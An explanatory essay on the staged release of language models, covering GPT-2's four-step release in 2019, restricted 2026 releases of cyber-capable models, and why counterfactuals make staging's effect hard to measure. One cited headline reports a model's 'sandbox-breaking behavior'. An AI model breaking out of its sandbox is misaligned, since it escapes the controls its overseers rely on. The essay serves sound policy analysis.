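# Staged release of language models, and why its effect is hard to measure

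## What is staged release, and what is it meant to achieve?

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps, with time between them to study the model, fix it or prepare for it. OpenAI used the term in 2019 to describe how it published its language model GPT-2, which came out in several sizes, starting with the smallest. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offered a new model to selected organisations but not, or not yet, to the public, chiefly because they feared attackers would use it to break into computer systems. In both periods the purpose was to limit misuse, which means people using a model to do harm, such as fraud, propaganda or attacks on computers.

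### Weights and servers

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text. A developer trains it on a very large amount of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to predict each next word better. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, describes a model trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Training adjusts numbers called weights or parameters, of which the largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone with a copy of them can run the model and alter it.

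A developer can publish a model's weights for anyone to download, or it can keep them and run the model on its own servers. In the second case, customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests. This lets the developer record what people ask, refuse some requests and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and users can disable the safety controls. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of AI dangers and precautions, lists as a separate danger that nobody can decommission a model whose weights are public.

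A company can withdraw a model from its servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Anthropic took two models offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a United States government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, it restored one of the two to a small group of users. No company could withdraw published weights in this way. Withdrawal only stops further use, however, so a customer keeps any attack program already written with the model's help.

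*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places ways of releasing a model on a six-level scale from secrecy to openness. Its examples are systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for others to download.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
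| Gradual or staged | The system in steps over a set time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Simple use on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Use through software, sometimes with further training of the model | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | GPT-2 today |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

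Staged release doesn't quite fit this list because it describes a move from one level to another, while the other five levels describe what outsiders can do at a given moment. This is why GPT-2 appears twice. Solaiman treats gating, the choice of who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosting or downloads. She considers it unreliable for downloads because any approved user can share the file.

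We also can't tell from the scale who can use a model in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta had published, required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors. That expense is something of a barrier for a petty criminal, but not a lasting one. The paper also describes a cut-down version of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, that runs on a personal computer.

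### From staging by size to staging by access

In May 2019, OpenAI defined staged release as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". Under this definition, a developer stages the release by size, publishing smaller versions of a model first and the largest last. OpenAI used size as a proxy for ability because the smaller versions of GPT-2 wrote less coherent text. Once it had published a version's weights, it could not recall them.

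Staging by access means giving one model first to selected users and later to the public, usually on the developer's own servers. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) lists the groups a developer might choose among, from its own staff through governments, outside auditors and researchers to the general public. OpenAI did some of this in 2019, when it shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with partners before publishing them, but it called that "partnership-based sharing" and treated it as separate from staged release.

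Later writers used the term more broadly. Solaiman's category already included Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose developer offered hosted use before publishing the weights. Gipiškis and colleagues listed two kinds of staged release separately. In one, the developer offers a model through an API and publishes the weights only if it is confident that the danger is minimal. In the other, the developer widens access to a hosted model from a few customers to many, and may never publish the weights. According to the forum post *Staged release*, the meaning had become vaguer since GPT-2, and the term had no precise definition for models on servers.

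The newer sense now appears in regulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists "staging the access to the model" among the precautions companies can take under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the sequence as access for registered API users first, then wider access after successful monitoring. By 2026 this was the ordinary meaning. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google released its Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and called this a "phased approach", in which testers would give feedback before the model became widely available.

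The change of meaning affects what evidence is available. Staging by size lets everyone study a weaker model, whereas staging by access lets a few people study the full model, and everyone else has to rely on their reports.

### Withholding, and release with safeguards

A staged release ends in full release, when anyone can obtain or use the model that the developer held back. A developer that never intends full release is withholding the model, which is a different policy even if it looks the same on the first day. The distinction is not always clear. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In a passage quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, it said that it did not plan to make that model generally available but hoped eventually to offer models of the same class at scale. Mythos Preview itself was therefore withheld, and its limited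 release counts as a stage only if one treats the whole class of models as the thing being released.

A developer can also release a strong model to everyone at once and block the dangerous uses. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which hands questions on some topics to a weaker model. A developer can combine this approach with staged release. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model, offered to vetted organisations as Mythos and to the public, with safeguards, as Fable. The public then has the model but not the blocked abilities, which have not been fully released.

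Safety may not be the only motive for staged release. *Google ha presentado Gemini 4 pero casi nadie puede usarlo* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, points out that restricted access also protects a company's lead over its competitors.

### Five ways staging could reduce harm

Staging by size rests mainly on the hope that a weaker model teaches people what to expect of a stronger one. The developer publishes the small model, outsiders use and perhaps misuse it, and the developer learns from their findings whether to delay, change or go ahead with the next size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on GPT-2, presents staged release as allowing time to analyse risks and benefits as model sizes increase. This requires the small model to be a fair guide to the large one, which it may not be, since Gipiškis and colleagues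 note that some abilities emerge in larger models but not in smaller ones with similar training. Misuse must also leave traces. With published weights it often leaves none, so OpenAI had to rely partly on "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" when deciding on its second size. Finally, the findings must be able to change the decision, because a developer that would publish the next size regardless gains nothing by waiting for them.

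Releasing a model to a small group first can also expose faults while they affect few people. If these users report a fault, the developer can repair it before the public gets access. This is easier when the developer hosts the model, because it can update every running copy at once. But a small group is likely to miss rare faults. A fault that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a trial of 100,000 conversations, but would appear about a hundred times in a public service with 100 million. Vetting also favours users who behave well, so they may not reveal how the model could be misused. A bank's security team, for example, has little reason to try out a romance fraud. Solaiman cites Meta's Galactica model, whose public online demonstration Meta retracted within three days after the public pointed out risks such as disinformation. The value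 of a narrow trial also depends on the developer's other precautions. The post *Staged release* argues that staging is nearly superfluous for a company that tests its models well before release and monitors their use well afterwards, and more important for one that does these things badly.

The restricted releases of 2026 rely most on a third idea, that defenders get a head start. For a time, selected users have an ability that the public, including attackers, does not yet have. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the page for the programme through which it shared Mythos Preview, uses the phrase "head start". The defenders use the model to find flaws in software, write repairs and get them installed before attackers can search for the same flaws with a similar tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write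 a working attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, so a repair that users have not installed may protect very little. The selected defenders must also be the people who maintain the software that attackers would target. Most importantly, attackers must lack the ability in the meantime. The head start ends early if the weights leak, as Stable Diffusion's did 12 days after hosted use began, or if someone else builds a replica, meaning a model of similar ability. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that a single competitor with an equally capable, unrestricted model is enough to undo everyone else's restraint.

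OpenAI's own account in 2019 put more weight on society at large. The first stage would show people what was coming, so that readers could grow more sceptical of what they see online, researchers could build tools to detect machine-written text, and governments could write rules before the full model was released. But people can only adapt to what they understand, and they may learn little when release is staged by access. Xataka notes that the published results for Gemini 4 Argon came from Google itself, with little independent verification. People also need enough time between stages to adapt, and Solaiman estimates that substantial research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. A harder condition to meet is that the delay itself must help, not just the news about the model. O'Brien reports that American officials grew more concerned after Anthropic warned how good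 Mythos was at finding software flaws, and that in June President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release. The warning might have led to the same order, perhaps sooner, if Anthropic had released the model to everyone that day.

Finally, developers can treat a release as a rehearsal for more dangerous models. OpenAI called its decision on GPT-2 an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and hoped it would serve as a case study for the field. In April 2026, Anthropic planned a more technical rehearsal, in which it would try new safeguards on a less risky model and refine them before offering models like Mythos widely. A rehearsal is useful if mistakes on the weaker model do little harm, the lessons carry over to the stronger one, and the people who make the later decision have learned them. Competitors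 also need to go along, since one company's caution does little about another company's models. Any benefit comes with a later model, so measuring only the harm from the staged model would miss it.

### The missing comparison

A counterfactual is what would have happened if someone had decided differently. A man who goes to bed early with a cold and wakes up well cannot tell whether he would have recovered without the early night.

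The effect of a staged release is the harm that would have occurred under the alternative, usually an immediate full release, minus the harm under the staged release over the same period. This effect may be close to zero if the model has little marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. It could be negative if, for instance, defenders without early access lack a tool that would have protected them while attackers find another. Developers can publish process measures, which count what people did in the time gained, such as the number of flaws they repaired. These show that one step towards reducing harm took place, but they don't measure the harm avoided, because that depends on a release that never happened. The question is therefore whether staged release reduces harm, by how much, and what evidence could settle the matter when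 only one of the two outcomes can be observed.

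## What did OpenAI do with GPT-2 in 2019, and what did it find?

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters, came out in February 2019, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older writing uses those figures.) During this time, OpenAI and its research partners studied how convincing the model's text was, whether extremists could adapt the model and whether software could recognise its output. OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but no working tools.

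### From an experiment to a policy

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent text, but it also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water. Users typically needed a few tries to get a good sample. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable.

OpenAI feared that people would use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People could already do this by hand, so the worry was mainly about scale and cost. OpenAI also pointed out that further training would give users more control over the model's output. For instance, after training GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, OpenAI could have it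 write a review with a chosen star rating and product category.

OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model, then turned to a staged release three months later. In its February announcement, it said that it was not releasing the trained model, described the publication of a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. A reader at the time could fairly conclude that OpenAI meant to keep the full model to itself. The term "staged release" appeared only in May, when OpenAI updated the same page. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) called this a revision of OpenAI's stance.

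OpenAI did not begin with a public plan for what each stage should test, which limits how much we can learn from the case. In May it listed the factors behind its second release, but gave no thresholds for them. The factors included how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help this took, when others were likely to publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. In August OpenAI said that it expected to publish the full model within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version might change this. It published the full model in November, as expected.

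| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released or shared at the same time | What it cited in favour of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text, and a technical paper | The full model might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; the two larger models, to partners only | Less risk than the full model, and many others could train a similar one |
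| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a standard legal agreement for sharing models | No malicious use found, and several useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text, and a description of the model's biases | Readers found it barely more credible than the August version |

By November, other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay therefore had little to do with keeping an ability from attackers.

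### How convincing was the text?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University studied how readers judged GPT-2's writing. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of the people in one group found its articles credible, while 83% said the same of real articles from the New York Times. The researchers had simulated a modern disinformation operation, in which a person generates many samples and picks some to show to readers, so the 72% reflects a person and a model working together. A propagandist would realistically work this way, but the figure doesn't measure how much labour the model would save. In the same announcement, OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version and said that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general.

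The Cornell team later surveyed people to give each model size a credibility score out of ten. OpenAI reported 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. Each step roughly doubled the parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI concluded that the full model would add little to what people could already do with the August version, and said this made it more inclined to release the full model.

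That argument is sensible for the danger of a single article, but it applies less well to scale, which was OpenAI's original worry. A larger model might need fewer attempts to produce a usable article, or might stay on topic for longer, and a survey about credibility could miss both. If a propagandist can use every second sample instead of every fifth, the cost of a campaign falls even though the articles readers see are no more convincing.

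The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compared the full model with a version it had published three months earlier. If we compare it with the May version instead, the difference is 0.84 points, more than four times as large. A developer that moves in small enough steps can describe each one as marginal, even if they add up to a large change. The survey is therefore a good reason to think the last step was safe if the one before it was, but we can't use it to judge whether the whole series was safe.

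### Could extremists adapt it?

OpenAI gave access to GPT-2 to researchers at a Middlebury Institute of International Studies centre that studies terrorism and extremism. They fine-tuned the model for four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of chosen texts so that it takes on their style and content. According to OpenAI, the resulting models could generate synthetic propaganda for each position.

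The study showed that such misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted to do it or that the output would recruit anyone. It is also unclear whether these groups lack propaganda. The study also found that detection software did badly on the fine-tuned models' text, although its results could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating text by machine.

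OpenAI could not prevent people from fine-tuning a published model, so the finding applied to the sizes already public as well as the one it was still holding back. The finding was arguably a reason to hesitate about releasing any of them.

### Why was a 95% detector not good enough?

OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model that is good at classifying text, to distinguish the full GPT-2's output from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. OpenAI reported that the detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, and judged this too low for anyone to rely on the detector alone.

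Most text online comes from people, so even a detector that is usually right can flag more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose a social network carries a million posts a day and a machine wrote 10,000 of them. A detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of post would catch 9,500 of the machine's posts, but it would also flag 49,500 posts by people. About five out of six flagged posts would therefore be human. With 99.9% accuracy, only about one in eleven would be. In August OpenAI estimated that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy on many kinds of generated text. Real adversaries would also try to evade detection, for example by fine-tuning the model or changing the method used to select each word.

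OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as which account posted a text and when. It also found that larger models' text was harder to recognise, but that detectors trained on this text were more accurate and robust. This was a drawback of releasing the smaller models first, because defenders who had only those models had to train detectors on text that was easier to recognise.

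OpenAI partly solved this in May by publishing sample texts from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each combination of model and settings. Outsiders could then study the full model's writing six months before they could run it, though they could not use the samples to test the effects of fine-tuning it. The University of Texas at Austin, another of OpenAI's partners, studied that question under a private agreement.

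### What did OpenAI see on the forums?

OpenAI also looked for real-world misuse. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, describes how OpenAI monitored forums and chat groups where people often discussed disinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. OpenAI wanted to learn what criminals with low or moderate skill thought of language models. It found considerable discussion of misuse after GPT-2's first release in spring 2019, but after that it found fewer cases of people experimenting and no successful deployments.

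In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss whether GPT-2 could help with spam and phishing, but had not seen them write code or instructions for doing so. OpenAI admitted that it could not know of every threat.

The largest gap in the monitoring concerned the most capable attackers. Well-resourced groups, many of them working for states, do not usually discuss their operations in open forums, so OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts. The analysts had noticed no change in such groups' operations since GPT-2's release. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports the assessment that these groups might have little reason to invest in language models, because nobody had convincingly shown that the models were much better than existing ways of producing text, and methods for controlling their output were at an early stage.

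That explanation is plausible, but the analysts could only report changes they could notice. If a state agency had replaced some of its human writers with GPT-2 but kept the same accounts, targets and messages, the analysts might have seen no difference. Detection software was not good enough to show whether this had happened. The monitoring is therefore reasonable evidence about amateurs who talk in public but weak evidence about anyone else.

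### Malicious interest followed the news

According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI found in its monitoring that discussion of misuse was correlated with media coverage of language models. In early 2019, OpenAI caused much of that coverage by announcing that it had a model that might be dangerous to release.

We can't tell from a correlation whether the press drew people to the subject or reporters and forum users were both reacting to OpenAI's releases. In either case, people seem to have become interested because GPT-2 was in the news rather than because someone had made money with it. This may explain why so much of the talk produced no results.

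There is some sign of a similar pattern today, but it is far from uniform. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums that uses data from the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, counted the threads on 11 AI-related topics each month from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It found a small burst of discussion around the release of Google's Gemini 1.5. Discussion of AI's effect on employment rose sharply when Claude 4 and GPT-5 came out, which suggests that cybercriminals share some of the public's worries. But discussion of AI image generation stayed steady even as new models appeared. The thread counts also don't show whether any of this discussion led to attacks.

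The attention effect complicates the comparison with an immediate full release. A developer that holds back a model and explains why also draws the attention of people who might misuse it. If OpenAI had put all four sizes online in February with a dry technical paper, attackers would have had the full model sooner, but fewer of them might have thought of looking for it. If it had released everything with the same warnings, they would have had the full model just as soon, and the warnings would have drawn their attention to it. The effect of staging depends on which of these two releases we compare it with, and we cannot learn from OpenAI's monitoring how either would have gone.

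OpenAI could not have kept quiet either, because it meant the first stage partly as a warning, and a warning that reaches newspaper readers will also reach fraudsters. Such a warning helps if researchers make better use of it than fraudsters, and as far as anyone could see in 2019, researchers did. MIT Technology Review reported that several people outside OpenAI's partnerships had begun to work on detecting machine-written text, whereas people on the forums mostly just talked.

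### Which findings needed the delay?

OpenAI learned a fair amount in nine months, but it could have learned much of it without releasing smaller versions of the model to the public first. The Cornell surveys needed text samples and readers, the Middlebury study needed a copy of the model, and the detector needed a large supply of the model's output. OpenAI could have arranged all of this privately before it announced GPT-2, then published every size at once with the results.

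They could also have done the same work after a full release, and more people could have joined in, but the results would have come too late to affect the release decision. This is the main argument for finishing such studies before a full release, and it applies equally to private testing and staged release.

Defenders didn't always get to use the time that staged release gained. OpenAI published its detector for the full model's text together with the full model, so a social network that wanted to install the detector had no head start over a spammer who downloaded GPT-2 the same day. The sample texts that OpenAI released in May were more useful, since they gave researchers outside the partnerships six months to build their own detectors.

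OpenAI did need to stage the release by size to gather evidence from actual use of the smaller versions. It learned more about benefits than harms from that use. Its record of events in 2019 includes a website that let anyone try GPT-2 in a browser and a tool that used it to complete programmers' code. The forum monitoring also relied on people using the smaller versions, and it gave OpenAI some reassurance about the risk from amateurs before it published the larger ones.

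OpenAI also found that its restraint affected other developers, which it could not have discovered by testing in private. Hugging Face built a conversational demonstration on GPT-2 and decided not to release the large model. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of Grover, their own system for writing news articles. The start-up AI21 Labs published its text generator only in a size equivalent to the GPT-2 and Grover versions that were already public. OpenAI concluded that coordination was "difficult, but possible". These developers might have been cautious anyway, but AI21 at least described its choice in terms of what others had published.

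The finding about press coverage needed an announcement and somebody watching the forums. It did not need a delay at all.

### Was it a publicity stunt?

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) that academics who worked on language had reacted largely with hostility. They said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI could have no reason to withhold it except to generate hype. Howard agreed that GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier model, with no real leap in method. But he thought the academics were missing the point. Every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by GPT-2, and he believed that showing something can be done often matters more than solving the engineering problem.

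The online AI magazine The Gradient published an essay on each side of the dispute. Eric Zelikman, then a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). Critics had said GPT-2 was nothing special, and he responded by citing its results on LAMBADA, a test in which a model must predict a word from a long passage. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the right word. The previous best score was 99, GPT-2 reached 8.6, and people score roughly 1 to 2. Most of the gain came from more data and computing power, as the critics said, but that would hardly matter to someone using the model for propaganda.

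Zelikman defended the publicity, arguing that law-makers don't act on quiet warnings and that refusing to release the model had started a necessary conversation. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt to design a gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Outsiders can't determine OpenAI's motives, and the company may well have been both worried and glad of the attention. Whatever the motive, OpenAI's own monitoring supports the complaint about fanfare to some extent, because the publicity seems to have also interested the wrong people.

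### Would openness have protected people better?

*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) argued that OpenAI should publish GPT-2. Its author, Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor at the magazine, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about them doesn't protect anyone, whereas deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let schoolchildren do the same, and society survived because everyone knew about it. Zhang expected people to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way, and he thought that open models would make more people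 aware of it than a research blog could.

Zelikman replied that text is different because we use photographs mostly to support what somebody has told us, whereas almost all human communication about the world happens in words. He was particularly worried about astroturfing, the faking of popular support. People had spotted a flood of fake comments on American internet regulation because the wording was nearly identical. With GPT-2, a campaign could produce any number of short comments that all read differently. Readers who knew about this could suspect every comment, but they still would not know which ones to ignore.

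He considered how people might adapt and found a drawback to each approach. Websites could verify every user's identity, but users would lose their anonymity, and only about 0.1% of Twitter users were verified at the time. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would formalise echo chambers. They could write at greater length, since GPT-2 lost coherence in long texts, but few people want to write an essay every time they comment, and a better model would soon be able to write coherent long texts too.

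I think it fair to treat this as the central disagreement of the two essays.

Zhang's remedy works best against a single forged article, which a wary reader can check against other sources. Zelikman worries about volume, and scepticism helps less there because a reader who distrusts everything also stops listening to real people.

The two also disagreed about how good GPT-2 was. Zhang noticed that in OpenAI's showpiece, a story about unicorns in the Andes, the animals had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He thought none of the published samples was good enough to misuse directly. Zelikman answered that fake news had never needed to be consistent, as long as it roughly repeated its headline. The Cornell result of 72% later supported Zelikman's view on this point, at least when a person chose the samples.

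OpenAI may still have been early. Jack Clark, its policy director in 2019, looked back on the decision in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). He drew a lesson from financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but still have little chance of getting the timing right.

### Research, copying and the length of the delay

Zhang also objected that withholding models harms research. Scientists in the field made rapid progress because they could build on each other's work without first repeating it, and he feared that others would follow OpenAI's example. Open models also let outsiders check extraordinary claims. People would probably believe OpenAI without checking, he wrote, but less honest developers would make claims too. Zelikman accepted that the model had legitimate research uses and proposed giving it to some non-profit institutions under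 contract. This would help the chosen institutions, but not an unknown student with a good idea. Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University who had built an open copy of GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that withholding slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for recognising the text they generated.

The most practical objection was that others could copy the model. Howard estimated the cost from the previous model, which OpenAI had trained for a month on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 was about ten times as large, so a month's training would take 80 processors, which anyone could rent for about $50,000. He doubled this figure to allow for trial and error. A patient group could instead buy eight processors and finish in ten months for around $20,000. On these figures, withholding the model would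 delay copying by at least a couple of months. It would stop small organisations, some of which might have helped with defence, but not a foreign government that wanted to influence an election. Howard expected misuse to come sooner if OpenAI published the model and defences to be weaker if it didn't, and he said he did not know which was worse.

OpenAI had conceded in its first announcement that others could reproduce the model. It claimed only that its strategy would initially limit how many organisations did so and give the field more time for discussion. Zelikman expected a copy within months, and admitted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from GPT-2 could easily pay for their own. He valued the extra time because law-makers could use it.

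The two essays disagreed less than their titles suggest. Zhang accepted that a short delay could stop a quick attacker from acting before the public had understood the news, and asked OpenAI to commit to a specific date. Zelikman would probably have supported a delay of some months if he had believed that law and research norms would catch up in any fixed period. But he didn't, and he thought a flat refusal to release the model would put more pressure on lawmakers than a date would. OpenAI published the full model after nine months, without naming a date in advance or waiting for new laws.

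## Why does the outcome not show whether a staged release worked?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps in 2019, and its monitoring found no successful misuse. The delay may have prevented misuse, or there may have been little risk of it to begin with. To tell which, we would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model at once. Even if monitoring had found misuse, we still wouldn't know whether the delay had reduced the harm.

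### One outcome out of two

Statisticians call these two histories potential outcomes. A patient, a school class or a whole society would have one result under a treatment and another under the alternative, and the effect of the treatment is the difference between them. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, credits the statistician Donald Rubin with first applying this idea to causation, in 1974. Nobody can observe both results for the same case, which Holland calls the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

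The effect of a staged release is Y(immediate) − Y(staged), where Y is the harm under each kind of release. Suppose fraudsters do £40 million of damage with a model in the year after its staged release. We can observe that damage, but not the damage they would have done after an immediate release. If they would have done £100 million, staging prevented £60 million of damage. If they would have done £40 million either way, it prevented none. If they would have done only £10 million, perhaps because more defenders would also have had the model, staging added £30 million of damage.

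If a staged release leads to no harm, staging can't have increased harm, because an immediate release could not have done less harm than none. But staging may have prevented a lot of harm, a little, or none.

Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to an alternative. Staging probably has less harm to prevent if the alternative is hosting a model with safeguards, as with Fable 5, than if the alternative is publishing the weights.

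The effect may still be knowable despite the missing outcome, and Holland describes two ways around the problem. One, which scientists often use, is to assume that a thing would have behaved as it did before. When someone flicks a switch and a light comes on, we credit the switch because we assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. We would be less sure if the light had been flickering all evening. A developer might similarly compare the harm before and after a model's full release. But by then people have had months to prepare, so the comparison shows only the effect of a late full release. For GPT-2, the harm after the full release in November 2019 doesn't show how much harm a full release that February would have caused.

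The other way is to compare average outcomes across many cases, some with the treatment and some without. This can show the average effect of staging, but not its effect on any particular release. According to Holland, both methods rest on assumptions that nobody can test directly.

### Two readings of every outcome

Because one history is always missing, people fill it in with what they already believe.

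| What the developer did | What followed | Reading in favour of staging | Reading against staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged the release | No visible misuse | Caution worked | There was no danger |
| Staged the release | Visible misuse | The danger was real, so caution was right | Caution failed |
| Released at once | No visible misuse | The developer was lucky | Staging would have been pointless |
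| Released at once | Visible misuse | The developer should have waited | Attackers would have found another tool |

OpenAI (2024) treated both the absence of observed misuse and actual misuse as support for its caution, in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a United States government agency that had asked about models with public weights. OpenAI wrote that it had not observed significant misuse of GPT-2 and that "this gave us the confidence to openly release the full model weights". Later in the comment, it described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI cited this as a reason to keep the weights of its best models on its own servers, because hackers with their own copies would not have needed access through OpenAI.

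These two arguments are compatible, and both are defensible. OpenAI said that the lack of misuse of GPT-2 made it more comfortable about the next step, not that staging had prevented misuse. Its argument about the hackers is that a company can close an account but cannot recall a file it has released. This does not show how much harm closing the accounts prevented, since the hackers may have had other tools.

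In *The revenge of Claude Mythos* (June 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that some of the people behind the GPT-2 announcement, who had since moved to Anthropic, had been repeating the same routine of "Scare, hype, release" for seven years. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release. Marcus wrote that "the world has not ended" and that Anthropic had added some guardrails and put the model on sale. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped in between.

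But the public got only Fable 5, with its safeguards. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reported that Anthropic kept Mythos restricted because of cybersecurity concerns, and that about 150 organisations had received the earlier preview. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) described much the same arrangement five months later. The calm that Marcus describes followed a restricted release, so it can't show that an unrestricted one would have been harmless.

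Marcus's argument about incentives is stronger, because a company does gain from the news that its product is frighteningly good. The company would gain whether or not the danger was real, so its incentive is a reason to discount its warnings but doesn't show that they were false.

### How much can we learn from silence?

We can illustrate this with invented numbers and Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose 20% of models like the one in question are dangerous. If a developer stages the release of a dangerous model, there is an 80% chance that nobody sees any misuse. If the developer releases it to everyone at once, that chance is 30%. For a harmless model, it is 98% either way, with minor abuse or false alarms in the other 2% of cases.

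Now imagine 1,000 such models, of which 200 are dangerous and 800 harmless.

| | All staged | All released at once |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models with no visible misuse | 160 | 60 |
| Harmless models with no visible misuse | 784 | 784 |
| Chance that a model with no visible misuse is dangerous | 17% | 7% |
| Dangerous models with visible misuse | 40 | 140 |
| Harmless models with visible misuse | 16 | 16 |
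| Chance that a model with visible misuse is dangerous | 71% | 90% |

If developers stage all the releases, 944 models show no misuse, and 160 of those are dangerous. Seeing no misuse therefore lowers the chance that a given model is dangerous only from 20% to about 17%. After an immediate release, it would lower that chance to about 7%. The better staging works, the less we can learn about a model from the absence of misuse, because a dangerous model under effective precautions looks much like a harmless one.

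A critic who concludes that there was no danger because nothing happened is claiming far more than the evidence supports. A developer makes the same mistake by becoming confident in a model because a restricted trial passed without incident.

OpenAI was in a slightly better position than this in 2019, because anyone could download the smaller versions of GPT-2. The lack of reported misuse of those versions was closer to the case in the right-hand column of the table, but it was only indirect evidence about the full model.

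Visible misuse is much stronger evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Under staging, it raises the probability of danger from 20% to about 71%. But it doesn't show whether staging reduced the harm in that case. In the example, staging cuts the number of dangerous models with visible misuse from 140 to 40, but that reduction comes from the assumed figures of 80% and 30%, which someone watching a single release would not know.

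### Why real releases are harder to read

The example is based on observers noticing all the misuse it counts as visible. If they missed half of it, the chance of danger would be about 19% after a staged release with no observed misuse, and about 14% instead of 7% after an immediate one. When monitoring is poor, even an immediate release with no observed misuse is weak evidence of safety.

How much misuse people detect also depends on how a model is released. OpenAI would probably never have noticed the state-backed hackers using its models if they had been running their own copies. A hosted model can therefore have a worse record than a downloadable one just because its developer keeps logs, so differences in reported misuse partly reflect how well each developer can detect it.

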